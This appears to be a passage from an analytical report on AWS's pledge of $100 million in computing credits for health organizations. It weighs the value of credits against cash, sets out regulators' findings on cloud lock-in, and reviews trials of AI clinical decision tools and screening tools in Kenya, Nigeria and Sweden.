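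Credits do more good than the same expense in cash when they are worth more to the recipient than they cost AWS. At the average cost, $150,000 in credits costs AWS about $92,000. The established clinic network gets at least $120,000 of value from them, so it is better off with the credits than with $92,000 in cash. A newcomer that values the credits at $50,000 would do better with the cash. When capacity is scarce, the credits cost AWS nearly $150,000, and almost any recipient would be at least as well off with that much cash. The economic case for credits is strongest when AWS has spare machines, and it had few in late 2026.

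### Taxes and accounts

AWS gets no tax saving from the difference between list price and cost, because US tax rules do not allow a company a charitable deduction for services it gives away. AWS can still deduct what it spends on electricity, wages and machines as ordinary business costs, but it could do that even if the machines were idle or serving a paying customer. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, costs of $61 million reduce its tax by about $13 million, leaving an after-tax cost of $48 million.

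Credits may nevertheless have a small tax advantage over cash. Since 2026, US companies have been able to deduct only the part of their total charitable giving that exceeds 1% of their taxable income, so a cash gift may bring no deduction. Cash given to a start-up or a foreign charity generally isn't deductible as a charitable gift at all. But the costs of running a data centre are deductible whoever uses it, which suits a programme open to companies and to applicants worldwide.

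The pledge will also be hard to find in Amazon's accounts. A company normally records revenue only for what it expects customers to pay, so services covered by free credits add nothing to AWS's sales. The cost of providing them is part of the general cost of AWS's data centres, so outsiders can see the margin of the whole business but not what AWS spent on the programme.

Recipients' accounts can be more informative. Under US accounting rules that took effect in 2021, nonprofits must list in-kind gifts separately from cash and explain how they valued them. The value should be close to the market price the nonprofit would have paid, which may be below AWS's list price. Because AWS can cancel credits at any time, a cautious accountant would probably record them as the nonprofit uses them. A charity that uses $150,000 of credits would then add $150,000 to both its reported income and its reported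 expenses. Its totals would make it look larger, but it would have no more money for salaries. Companies, governments and organizations outside the United States follow other rules, so adding up recipients' accounts would not give a reliable total for the programme.

### The pledge beside Amazon's sales and its data-centre programme

In the third quarter, AWS took in about $21 million an hour. At that rate, the whole $100 million pledge equals less than five hours of its sales, or about twelve and a half hours of its operating income. Spread over five years, the pledge is about one dollar in every 9,200 of AWS's current annual sales of $184 billion. In 2021, when AWS made its original health equity pledge of roughly $13 million a year, its sales were about $62 billion, so the new pledge is about half as large relative to sales.

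A sum that is small for AWS can still be large for a clinic, but the comparison suggests that AWS could have afforded a bigger pledge, or one that included some cash. A shortage of cash is a poor explanation for giving credits. Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over the 12 months to September 2026, because it is investing so heavily in AI, but $20 million a year is less than 0.05% of that amount.

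Only a month earlier, on 2 October 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, also announced a much larger commitment, Built Together, which will spend more than $1 billion over five years on communities near Amazon's data centres. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Amazon's answer to data center backlash* that the programme will cover the costs of certain community college courses that remain after financial aid. It will also pay to make over 30,000 homes and over 300 schools and other local buildings more energy-efficient. County officials and neighbourhood organizations will have a say in the rest of the spending, which could go on roads, fire equipment, housing or food assistance.

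The sum is larger because communities can block data centres that Amazon needs, whereas a rural clinic has no such leverage. Garman (2026) warned in *The race our nation can't afford to lose* that authorities across the United States were considering more than 100 moratoriums on data centres. New York had already imposed a statewide moratorium on large new centres in July, and only 35% of Virginians said in a poll that they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their area.

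Built Together also differs in form. Garman wrote that Amazon would provide resources and let communities decide how to use them, with "transparent reporting on outcomes". This is still only a promise, and some of the college courses train people for the kind of work data centres need. But the money can pay for food assistance, so a food bank near an Amazon data centre might be able to get money for food. A food bank elsewhere can apply to the health programme for computing credits to run its delivery software.

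### Programmes that combine credits with cash

AWS already combines the two in its Imagine Grant for nonprofits. AWS lists three awards for US applicants in the 2026 round.

| Award | Intended use | Maximum cash | Maximum credits | Cash share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | Generative or agentic AI | $200,000 | $100,000 | 67% |
| Go Further, Faster | Advanced cloud services, including AI | $150,000 | $100,000 | 60% |
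| Momentum to Modernize | Basic systems, such as moving servers to the cloud | $50,000 | $20,000 | 71% |

The cash is unrestricted, so a winner can spend it on engineers, phones or a nurse. AWS offers the most cash for the AI projects, and its own specialists help build them. This suggests that AWS recognizes how much such projects cost beyond computing. Its health programme encourages the same kind of project, using AI agents, but pledges only credits.

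But the Imagine Grant is much smaller. Between 2018 and early 2025, AWS awarded more than $14 million in cash, credits and expertise to over 130 nonprofits, or roughly $2 million a year. The grant is also open only to nonprofits based in six rich countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *The Amazon Web Services Imagine Grant launches the 2025 cycle* (Kratz, 2025) presented the last three as new. A US charity that works in Kenya can apply, but a Kenyan charity with no base in any of the six countries cannot. The health programme is open to both, and the Kenyan charity probably has more trouble raising cash for staff.

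Adding cash to the health programme would not be especially expensive. If AWS split the $100 million in the same proportions as a full Pathfinder award, two-thirds cash and one-third credits, the pledge would cost AWS about $87 million at its average margin. That is $26 million more than if the pledge were all credits, a difference of about $5 million a year. Recipients would get less computing but could hire people to make use of it.

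Horizon 1000, a programme of the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, also mixes money and technology. It starts in Rwanda and aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. OpenAI says the partners are committing $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support", while GeekWire reports "up to" $50 million. Neither divides the total between cash and services, so it is unclear whether Horizon 1000 is closer to the Imagine Grant or to a pure credit scheme. If the partners provide the full $50 million and reach their goal, the support will average $50,000 per clinic.

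Horizon 1000 has a much more specific plan than AWS's programme. Its tools are meant to help health workers with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and to give them medical information in local languages. In 2028, anyone can check whether 1,000 clinics have the tools, although that would measure reach, not health outcomes. Anthropic has a similar agreement with the Gates Foundation, but it is broader, covering education and economic mobility as well as health. It is worth $200 million over four years in grants, credits for Anthropic's Claude models and technical support.

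The Gates Foundation also plans to spend far more of its own money, at least $1 billion over two years, on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*. But its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that efficiencies from AI could not make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. Credits are even less able to fill that gap, because a clinic that has lost funding for its nurses cannot replace them with computing time.

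Unlike AWS's pledge of credits, an OpenAI Foundation fund gives only cash. *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 US nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. Recipients may use any company's AI tools or none, so they can buy AWS services or hire a caseworker if they need one more. But the fund is for community support services, the arts and local journalism in the United States, so most of the health organizations that AWS hopes to attract could not get these grants instead.

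## Whether credits tie recipients to AWS: findings of competition inquiries

A nonprofit that receives AWS credits rather than cash forfeits any unused credits if it changes its AI supplier. By then, it may also have built its service in a way that makes leaving expensive. Competition authorities in Britain, France and the European Union have examined how hard it is for customers to leave a large cloud supplier, and the British and French authorities also looked at credits.

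### How a free service becomes a monthly bill

A recipient can come to depend on AWS without anyone planning it. Suppose a clinic network uses its credits to build an agent that books appointments. Its engineer connects the agent to an AI model through Amazon Bedrock and stores the bookings in one of AWS's own databases, because both are ready to use and the credits cover them. Over the next two years, the engineer becomes an expert in AWS, the receptionists learn to work with the agent, and patients get used to calling it in the evening.

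When the credits end, the network can pay the bill itself, ask for more credits, shrink the service or move it to a cheaper supplier. If it shrinks the service, the agent might no longer answer in the evening. It can get more credits only if AWS has a suitable programme open at the time. To keep the whole service without relying on more credits or paying AWS's prices, the network has to switch suppliers.

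Customers who pay from the start can become dependent in the same way, but credits change how recipients choose a supplier. A charity spending its own money would probably compare suppliers and watch its bill. With $150,000 of free AWS services, it has little reason to do either, so it may end up with a service that costs more to run than it would have agreed to pay. But some recipients could not have built anything without credits, and for them a useful service that is hard to move may still be better than none.

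### Three costs of leaving

A customer that moves to another cloud supplier may have to pay the old one an egress fee for transferring its data out. The customer's engineers must rewrite software that relies on the old supplier's own databases, security settings or AI tools, and its staff must learn the new system.

Each cost depends on the project. The table compares a booking agent that holds 500 gigabytes of data with a one-petabyte research archive, about the size of Eve's Ark. All prices are assumptions, including the transfer fee of 5 cents per gigabyte.

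| Cost of leaving | Booking agent | Research archive |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring data | $25 | $50,000 |
| Rewriting software | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Retraining staff | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $35,025 | $57,000 |
| Total without the transfer fee | $35,000 | $7,000 |

Abolishing transfer fees would make the archive much easier to move but would hardly help the clinic network. If a rival charged $1,000 a month less than AWS, the network would need almost three years to recover the cost of moving its agent.

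### What regulators concluded about credits

In an opinion published in June 2023, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2023), named credits and egress fees as two practices that could affect competition across the whole cloud sector. According to Mondaq's *French competition authority publishes opinion on cloud computing*, credits let a potential customer discover a supplier's services and start building its systems around them, which may lock the customer in. The risk is greater if the supplier also offers free coaching and training, because young developers then get used to a single company's tools.

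According to LexBlog, the authority was especially concerned about credits that suppliers give through business support programmes, because these credits cost more and last longer. Smaller suppliers could not profitably match them. The Health Impact Initiative resembles such a programme, and its credits last up to two years.

However, the French authority presented these risks as scenarios, which show how credits could tie a customer to AWS but not how often this happens. Its opinion was also a market study, not a ruling that AWS had broken the law.

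Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was less worried. According to its *Summary of final decision* (2025), some companies and other interested parties told it that credits affect customers' incentives and make it harder for small suppliers to compete. The CMA examined how credits work and decided that they were not harming competition "at present", but that harm could arise if they grew in value or changed in scope.

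The two conclusions are compatible because the French authority described effects that credits could have, while the CMA assessed the effects they were having. The CMA asked whether credits weaken competition between suppliers. A pledge of $20 million a year worldwide is far too small to do that when British customers alone spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Individual recipients could still become tied to AWS, and the CMA's finding does little to help a charity that can't pay its bill.

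Neither authority singled out donations to health charities in its conclusions on credits. The CMA wrote about businesses and public services, which include British public hospitals, and the French authority's concern about free training was about universities and start-ups. A small charity probably has fewer engineers than most of these customers, so it could find switching providers technically harder.

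### How many customers change supplier

Ofcom, the communications regulator, began the British inquiry with a year-long study of the cloud market. It found that Amazon and Microsoft together held 70–80% of the British market, according to Capacity's *AWS hits back at CMA probe into £7.5bn UK cloud market*. Some businesses told Ofcom that switching or combining suppliers was too difficult. Ofcom was most concerned about egress fees, discounts and technical barriers, and in October 2023 it referred the market to the CMA.

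The CMA found that less than 1% of customers change their cloud supplier each year. More customers use several suppliers at once, but this is still unusual among small and medium-sized customers, and even large customers spend most of their money with one supplier. The CMA also estimated that AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area in 2024, and that both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

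The CMA concluded that commercial and technical barriers "lock customers into their initial choice of provider". This finding covers cloud customers in general, but it may matter more for the health programme than the CMA's view of credits, because credits influence that initial choice. A clinic that picks AWS because it is free for two years may still be using it long after the credits run out.

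The CMA found all three switching costs in practice. Egress fees take up the largest share of spending for smaller customers and for those that store a lot of data. Differences between suppliers' features make software hard to move, and staff often lack the skills to use another supplier. The CMA's summary does not give an average cost for any of the three, so it can't replace the invented prices in the table.

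The European Commission reached a similar view of AWS under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on very large digital platforms. On 18 November 2025 it began to investigate whether AWS should be a "gatekeeper" under the Act. AWS does not meet the Act's numerical thresholds, but the Commission can also designate a company because of its entrenched position. It gathered evidence from business users, competitors and others, with help from the Dutch competition authority.

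In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that it should designate both AWS and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. According to its announcement, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), both have "vast and entrenched user bases" and appear to benefit from lock-in and high switching costs. The announcement doesn't mention credits or nonprofits, or give figures for switching costs.

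The Commission said that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud supplier. Less than a year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played a limited role in that choice, though it expected the role to grow. The market may have changed between the two findings, or the two inquiries may have relied on evidence from different customers. If the Commission is right, free AI services are a more effective way to win customers than they were when the CMA assessed credits.

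*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission had drafted its decision. The Commission had not announced a decision by 6 December, but two unnamed sources expected it to designate AWS as a gatekeeper, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026). If designated, AWS would have six months to comply. It would have to make its services work with those of other companies and let customers take their data elsewhere, as Foo reported for Reuters.

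### AWS's reply

AWS disputes almost all of this. In its response to the CMA's provisional decision, AWS (2025) argued that customers can switch and use several suppliers whenever they want. It pointed out that Ofcom's and the CMA's own research found customers who use more than one supplier. It also objected that the CMA had set no benchmark for how much switching a healthy market should have. AWS wrote that businesses keep the same accounting software or email provider for years because it works, and that constant changes could make their systems less secure and less reliable.

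This objection is fair, because a switching rate below 1% could mean either that customers are trapped or that they are satisfied. The CMA's case is stronger than this rate alone because customers also told it about specific obstacles, and because high profits over many years suggest that competitors put limited pressure on prices.

AWS also denied that its technology keeps customers from switching providers. It wrote that its core computing, storage and database services use open interfaces and data formats, so customers can build systems that also run elsewhere. A recipient that builds this way from the start can reduce its dependence on AWS. But AWS acknowledged that it also has distinctive technology, as its competitors do. A small team in a hurry may well choose whichever service needs the least work.

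AWS said it cut its egress fees for sending data to the internet by almost 40% between 2018 and 2023, and that since November 2021 customers have been able to send out 100 gigabytes a month for free. As a result, it said, more than 90% of the customers who transfer data out pay nothing. Since March 2024, AWS has also waived the fees worldwide for customers who leave. It said that the remaining fees pay for a fast and secure network, and that surveyed customers did not see them as a barrier.

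The 90% figure describes everyday use, not departures. Moving a one-petabyte research archive out of AWS for free, at 100 gigabytes a month, would take more than 800 years. The waiver for departing customers would help the archive much more than the booking agent, because it would remove the largest cost in the archive's column of the table but save the booking agent only $25.

AWS's reasons for introducing the waiver are unclear because its explanation is redacted in the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. Google is on record as having considered the EU's new rules on switching when it set the terms of its own waiver.

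AWS has also warned that the EU's plans threaten investment and innovation in Europe, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026). In Britain it argued that a ban on egress fees could make other services more expensive, so that small customers would subsidize large ones. This would affect most health charities, which are small customers, but in its response AWS describes it as a possible effect and does not estimate its size.

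Credits lower the cost of trying a service, and lock-in becomes a problem mainly if the service works. A clinic can find out whether an agent suits its patients without risking money on computing. If the agent fails, the clinic has lost staff time but owes AWS nothing, provided it stays within its credits and turns the service off.

### Rules and promises on switching

In March 2026 the CMA decided not to open a formal investigation of AWS for the time being, although its inquiry group had recommended making one a priority. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists the voluntary changes AWS had offered instead. British customers who move at least one service to another supplier now have a contractual right to transfer their data for free within 180 days, up from 90. AWS also promised to charge them no more than cost for moving data between clouds they use side by side.

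The CMA wrote that the effect of these steps "remains to be seen" and planned to review progress after six months. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Mark Boost, who runs the small British cloud supplier Civo, said voluntary arrangements would have no real impact. His company competes with AWS and would benefit from stricter rules. In October, AWS reported further tools for connecting and managing several clouds, and Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) mentions free advice on using them.

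Neither the waiver nor the contract terms address the cost of rewriting software, but AI could reduce it. The CMA expects AI coding agents to make switching easier "at least to a degree". For the booking agent in the table, halving the engineering work would save $15,000, 600 times as much as the waiver.

Customers in the EU also have legal protection under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and caps switching fees at the supplier's own costs. From 12 January 2027 suppliers may not charge for switching, though they may still pass on the cost of transfers between clouds that a customer uses in parallel. A recipient in Kenya has no such right under EU law and depends on AWS's worldwide waiver, which AWS introduced voluntarily and could withdraw.

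France has gone further and regulated credits. A law of May 2024 limits their validity to one year, including any renewal, and forbids suppliers from requiring exclusivity in return. The government had already proposed the bill when the French authority published its opinion, as Mondaq noted.

This one-year limit probably applies to donated credits. The law defines a credit by what a supplier offers a customer, not by the supplier's motive, and it protects recipients that engage in "production, distribution or services". A clinic provides a service even if it treats patients for free. If so, AWS could not give a French clinic the two-year term that it offers under the Health Impact Initiative. But the law leaves the conditions for different types of credit to a government decree, so it is less certain that the limit applies to charities.

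A shorter credit term gives a clinic less time to become dependent on AWS, but it also means the clinic has to pay sooner. If a health project needs a year to get approval and connect its records, its credits might expire before it has treated anyone.

### Recipients whose credits ran out

AWS's published results for the Health Equity Initiative do not show how many recipients went on to pay AWS, obtained more credits, cut their services or left. Stories such as those of Hurone AI and FOLX date from when the programme was still running.

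Start-ups that use AWS evidently often worry about their credits running out. AWS's *Frequently asked questions* for start-ups covers whether AWS can extend credits that are about to expire and whether a company that used its credits by mistake can get more. The page is about a different programme from the health equity pledge, and it doesn't show how many companies have these problems.

The CMA's switching rate is a poor guide to how often these recipients switch, because most ordinary customers' bills change gradually, whereas a recipient's bill can jump from zero to several thousand dollars in a month. More recipients may therefore leave, and some may close their service. AWS could use its billing records to count those who stopped paying, but it would have to ask them whether they had moved to another supplier or shut down. It would also have to ask those who stayed whether they had looked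 at other suppliers and what moving would have cost.

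## What trials of comparable health tools found

Keeping a tool running after the credits expire matters to patients only if the tool improves health. Trials are the best way to find out, because they compare people who had a tool with similar people who did not. Most trials measure processes, such as whether a clinician chose a suitable drug or a mother went to her check-up. Fewer can detect a change in health outcomes. Better processes do not always make people healthier, because some mistakes are harmless and many patients recover whatever the clinician does.

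### An AI check on clinicians' work in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, which together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Obong'o and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that the patients come from every income group and include many from informal settlements. Most of them see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship but is not a doctor.

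Penda's AI Consult tool checks the officers' notes during each visit. When an officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and then shows a coloured signal. Green means the model found no problems, yellow offers advice the officer can ignore, and red opens a warning the officer has to read before continuing. The officer still makes every decision, so AI Consult is not an agent. But a clinic with AWS credits could build something similar on Amazon Bedrock.

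*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the first large study of the tool, covered 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians at 15 of the clinics. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the records found that this group made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the clinicians without it. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

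The patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All but one of the paper's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a more reliable test, a randomized trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm, for example from a missed diagnosis.

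Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. However, the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no effect or slight harm.

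NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The AI group had eight more patients with a failure than the other group, though readers could easily take the 23% figure to mean it had fewer. In absolute terms, the researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

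The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the Gates Foundation funded the trial and the health nonprofit PATH sponsored it. The foundation is spending heavily on AI tools for health workers and presumably hoped for a clearer benefit, so there is little reason to suspect that its funding produced the null result.

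### Why fewer errors did not mean healthier patients

The officers' records did improve in the randomized trial. Six Kenyan family physicians judged 2,000 of them without knowing who had used the tool. The odds that a record contained an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI Consult (confidence interval 25% to 134%), and the result for diagnoses was similar.

One explanation for the gap is that treatment rarely fails in primary care. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, pointed out that many patients have colds or other illnesses that pass without much help. At a failure rate of 2%, even a perfect tool could have prevented only about 94 failures in a group of this size. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen of PATH, another of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would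 need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The trial's main outcome may also have missed some benefits because follow-up lasted only 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sound that led to the diagnosis of a congenital heart defect. Without the warning, she said, she would have sent him home. His family might then not have discovered the defect for months, and the trial would have recorded a successful visit. One case cannot show how often the tool catches a serious illness.

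The officers also ignored much of the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The panel judged their decision on whether to follow it unjustified 72% of the time. The tool might have achieved more if the officers had trusted it more. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues found larger effects after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

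A less favourable explanation is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. The software reads an officer's notes and points out what is missing, and the panel judged those same notes. For specific decisions, Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved too few patients to rule out a useful effect, but none showed the clear improvement seen in the overall ratings.

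The only sign of a practical gain was that patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less each on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents per patient. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the 4 cents exclude the cost of building and maintaining the tool. Still, a small saving on every visit may be worthwhile for a clinic whose patients pay for their own medicine.

The trial also did not test whether AI brings care to people who lack it, the question that matters most for the first of AWS's three areas, because everyone in the trial had already reached a clinic. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved, told NPR that AI may help most by giving people quicker and more regular access to care, for example by drafting notes so that clinicians can see more patients. AI Consult did not shorten the median consultation, which lasted 11 minutes with or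 without it.

### Two sets of judges in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether better notes mean better care. The study involved 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In understaffed public clinics, such workers may be the only provider a patient sees. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank paid for the research.

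In each of 660 patient visits, a health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, then compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. Every patient had one plan from before the AI's advice and one from after it, so the researchers did not need to divide the patients into groups. But nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study could not measure whether the advice made patients healthier.

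The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported after 95% of visits that the AI tool had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones.

The researchers also asked three academic physicians to judge the plans for 59 patients from the written notes alone, with two reviewing each case. These reviewers saw a large improvement, although the physicians at the clinic had seen little.

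| Who judged the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before AI advice | Change after AI advice, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who examined the patients | 450 | 64% | −1 (−4 to +2) |
| The same physicians, for the cases that academics also reviewed | 59 | 93% | −4 (−13 to +6) |
| Academic physicians who read the notes | 59 | 63% | −16 (−24 to −7) |

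The confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper. The researchers picked the 59 cases because the first plan looked especially harmful or the AI seemed to have made a big difference, so the comparison shows how the two kinds of judge differ but not how often the AI helps.

The physicians at the clinic may not have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, while the clinic's physicians had spoken to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep to a stricter treatment. Either way, Korom and colleagues and Agweyu and colleagues based their findings on errors on the judgments of physicians who read records, and the Nigerian results suggest that such readers can be too generous to AI.

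Laboratory tests provided an objective check. After the AI's advice, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that turned out negative, which saves money. They also ordered more tests for urinary infections and anaemia, but almost all the additional tests went to patients who did not have these conditions. The advice did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have found.

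The health workers were supposed to filter out the AI model's bad advice, but they were a weak safeguard. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The model also could not make up for everything the health workers had missed in the examination. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded instead of the health workers' notes, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's.

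Newer models would probably give better advice. GPT-4o was an old model when the Kenyan trial appeared in June 2026, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time. But a stronger model given the same incomplete notes would still lack the information the health worker did not ask for.

For comparison, Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomized trial from 2023 in which the economist Edward Okeke tested sending one additional physician to public clinics in Nigeria. Quality of care and patient outcomes both improved significantly. This shows that care in such clinics can improve enough for a trial to detect better health. It does not prove that physicians are a better investment than software, because they cost far more than 4 cents per patient.

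### Text messages for mothers in Kenya

Jacaranda Health, a recipient of the Health Equity Initiative, runs a free text-message service called PROMPTS for pregnant women and new mothers. It sends advice suited to the stage of pregnancy, reminds women of appointments and lets them send questions to a help desk. An AI system sorts the questions by urgency and answers about 86% of them automatically. Trained staff answer the rest at any time of day, within a minute if the case is urgent. This automation makes the help desk more like the agents AWS is promoting than AI Consult is.

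For *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities, nearly all public, in eight counties. They randomly chose the facilities where women would be invited to join PROMPTS. About 85% of the women surveyed there later said they had received messages, compared with 9% at the other facilities. An earlier version of the paper, *Empowering patients across the maternal-newborn care continuum* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2024), reports that the US Agency for International Development funded the research and that five of the authors worked for Jacaranda.

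The researchers grouped their questions into six topics and found improvements in five: knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the content of check-ups after birth. Each improvement was between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations, which is small for any one woman. Answers to individual questions are easier to interpret.

| What the women reported | Without PROMPTS | With PROMPTS | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
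|---|---|---|---|
| At least four check-ups during pregnancy | 78% | 82% | 3 (0 to 6) |
| Recommended number of check-ups after birth | 41% | 48% | 7 (4 to 11) |
| Provider discussed family planning after birth | 53% | 61% | 7 (1 to 14) |
| Gave birth in a health facility | 98% | 99% | 1 (0 to 2) |
| Sought care for a newborn's danger sign | 22% | 23% | 1 (−1 to 3) |

The clearest gain was in check-ups after birth, which fewer than half of the women without PROMPTS attended as often as recommended. Even this gain is less certain than it looks in the table, because the confidence interval includes zero without the adjustment for differences between the women and facilities. The share of births at health facilities had almost no room to rise. Of the six topics, only seeking care for danger signs, such as bleeding or a newborn's fever, showed no significant overall effect. This is disappointing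 because a quick answer from the help desk about a danger sign could save a life.

These results all measure processes of care and rely on what the women reported. Women who had received months of messages about check-ups may have been more likely to say they had attended them. The trial was far too small to detect a change in deaths of mothers or babies.

AWS reported stronger results for the same service in its January 2024 announcement. It wrote that attendance at prenatal check-ups had increased by 27% among PROMPTS users and that twice as many mothers used family planning services after birth. In the trial, women invited to join PROMPTS attended an average of 4.73 check-ups during pregnancy and the others 4.65, a difference of less than 2% that was not statistically significant. AWS did not explain in the announcement how the 27% was measured. If it compares users with non-users, much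 of the difference could be due to existing differences between women who sign up and those who don't. The family planning claim has more support, because an earlier trial of a forerunner of PROMPTS, with fewer than 1,000 women, found greater use of these services.

The low price is the best argument for PROMPTS. Jacaranda estimates that it costs 74 cents per woman for as long as she uses it, including enrollment. If the 7-point gain is real, getting one more woman to attend the recommended check-ups after birth costs about $10. At that cost, even a small effect could be a good use of money in a service with more than two million users.

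The researchers could not tell how much of the effect was due to AI, because the women received advice, reminders and access to the help desk together. Ordinary scheduled text messages, which need very little computing, may account for most of the improvement. The facilities that offered PROMPTS were also due to receive training for nurses, but 97% of the women had given birth before the training was complete, so it probably made little difference.

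### AI in Swedish breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence for AI in women's health comes from Sweden, a rich country whose national health system usually has two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could take over part of this work. They randomly assigned women to the usual double reading or to a system in which AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

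The trial included 105,934 women. Its main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Screening either missed them or came too early to catch them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That is roughly 82 cases against 93.

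This 12% reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether screening with AI was worse than double reading by more than a small margin, and they found that it was not. Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the government funded the work, according to the trial's abstract in *The Lancet*.

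A panel of cancer experts, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, adds that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which appear before the next screening. The next screening might have caught many of the others in time, and some might never have caused harm. The panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not show whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

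For the health equity programme, the most relevant result may be the time saved for radiologists. A country with few radiologists could screen many more women if each radiologist had 44% less to read. But the Swedish system already had mammography machines, a way to invite women, and surgeons and drugs to treat those with cancer. In a region without these, credits for an AI reader would not create a screening programme. The AI would also need testing on local women before anyone relied on it.

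### Nutrition

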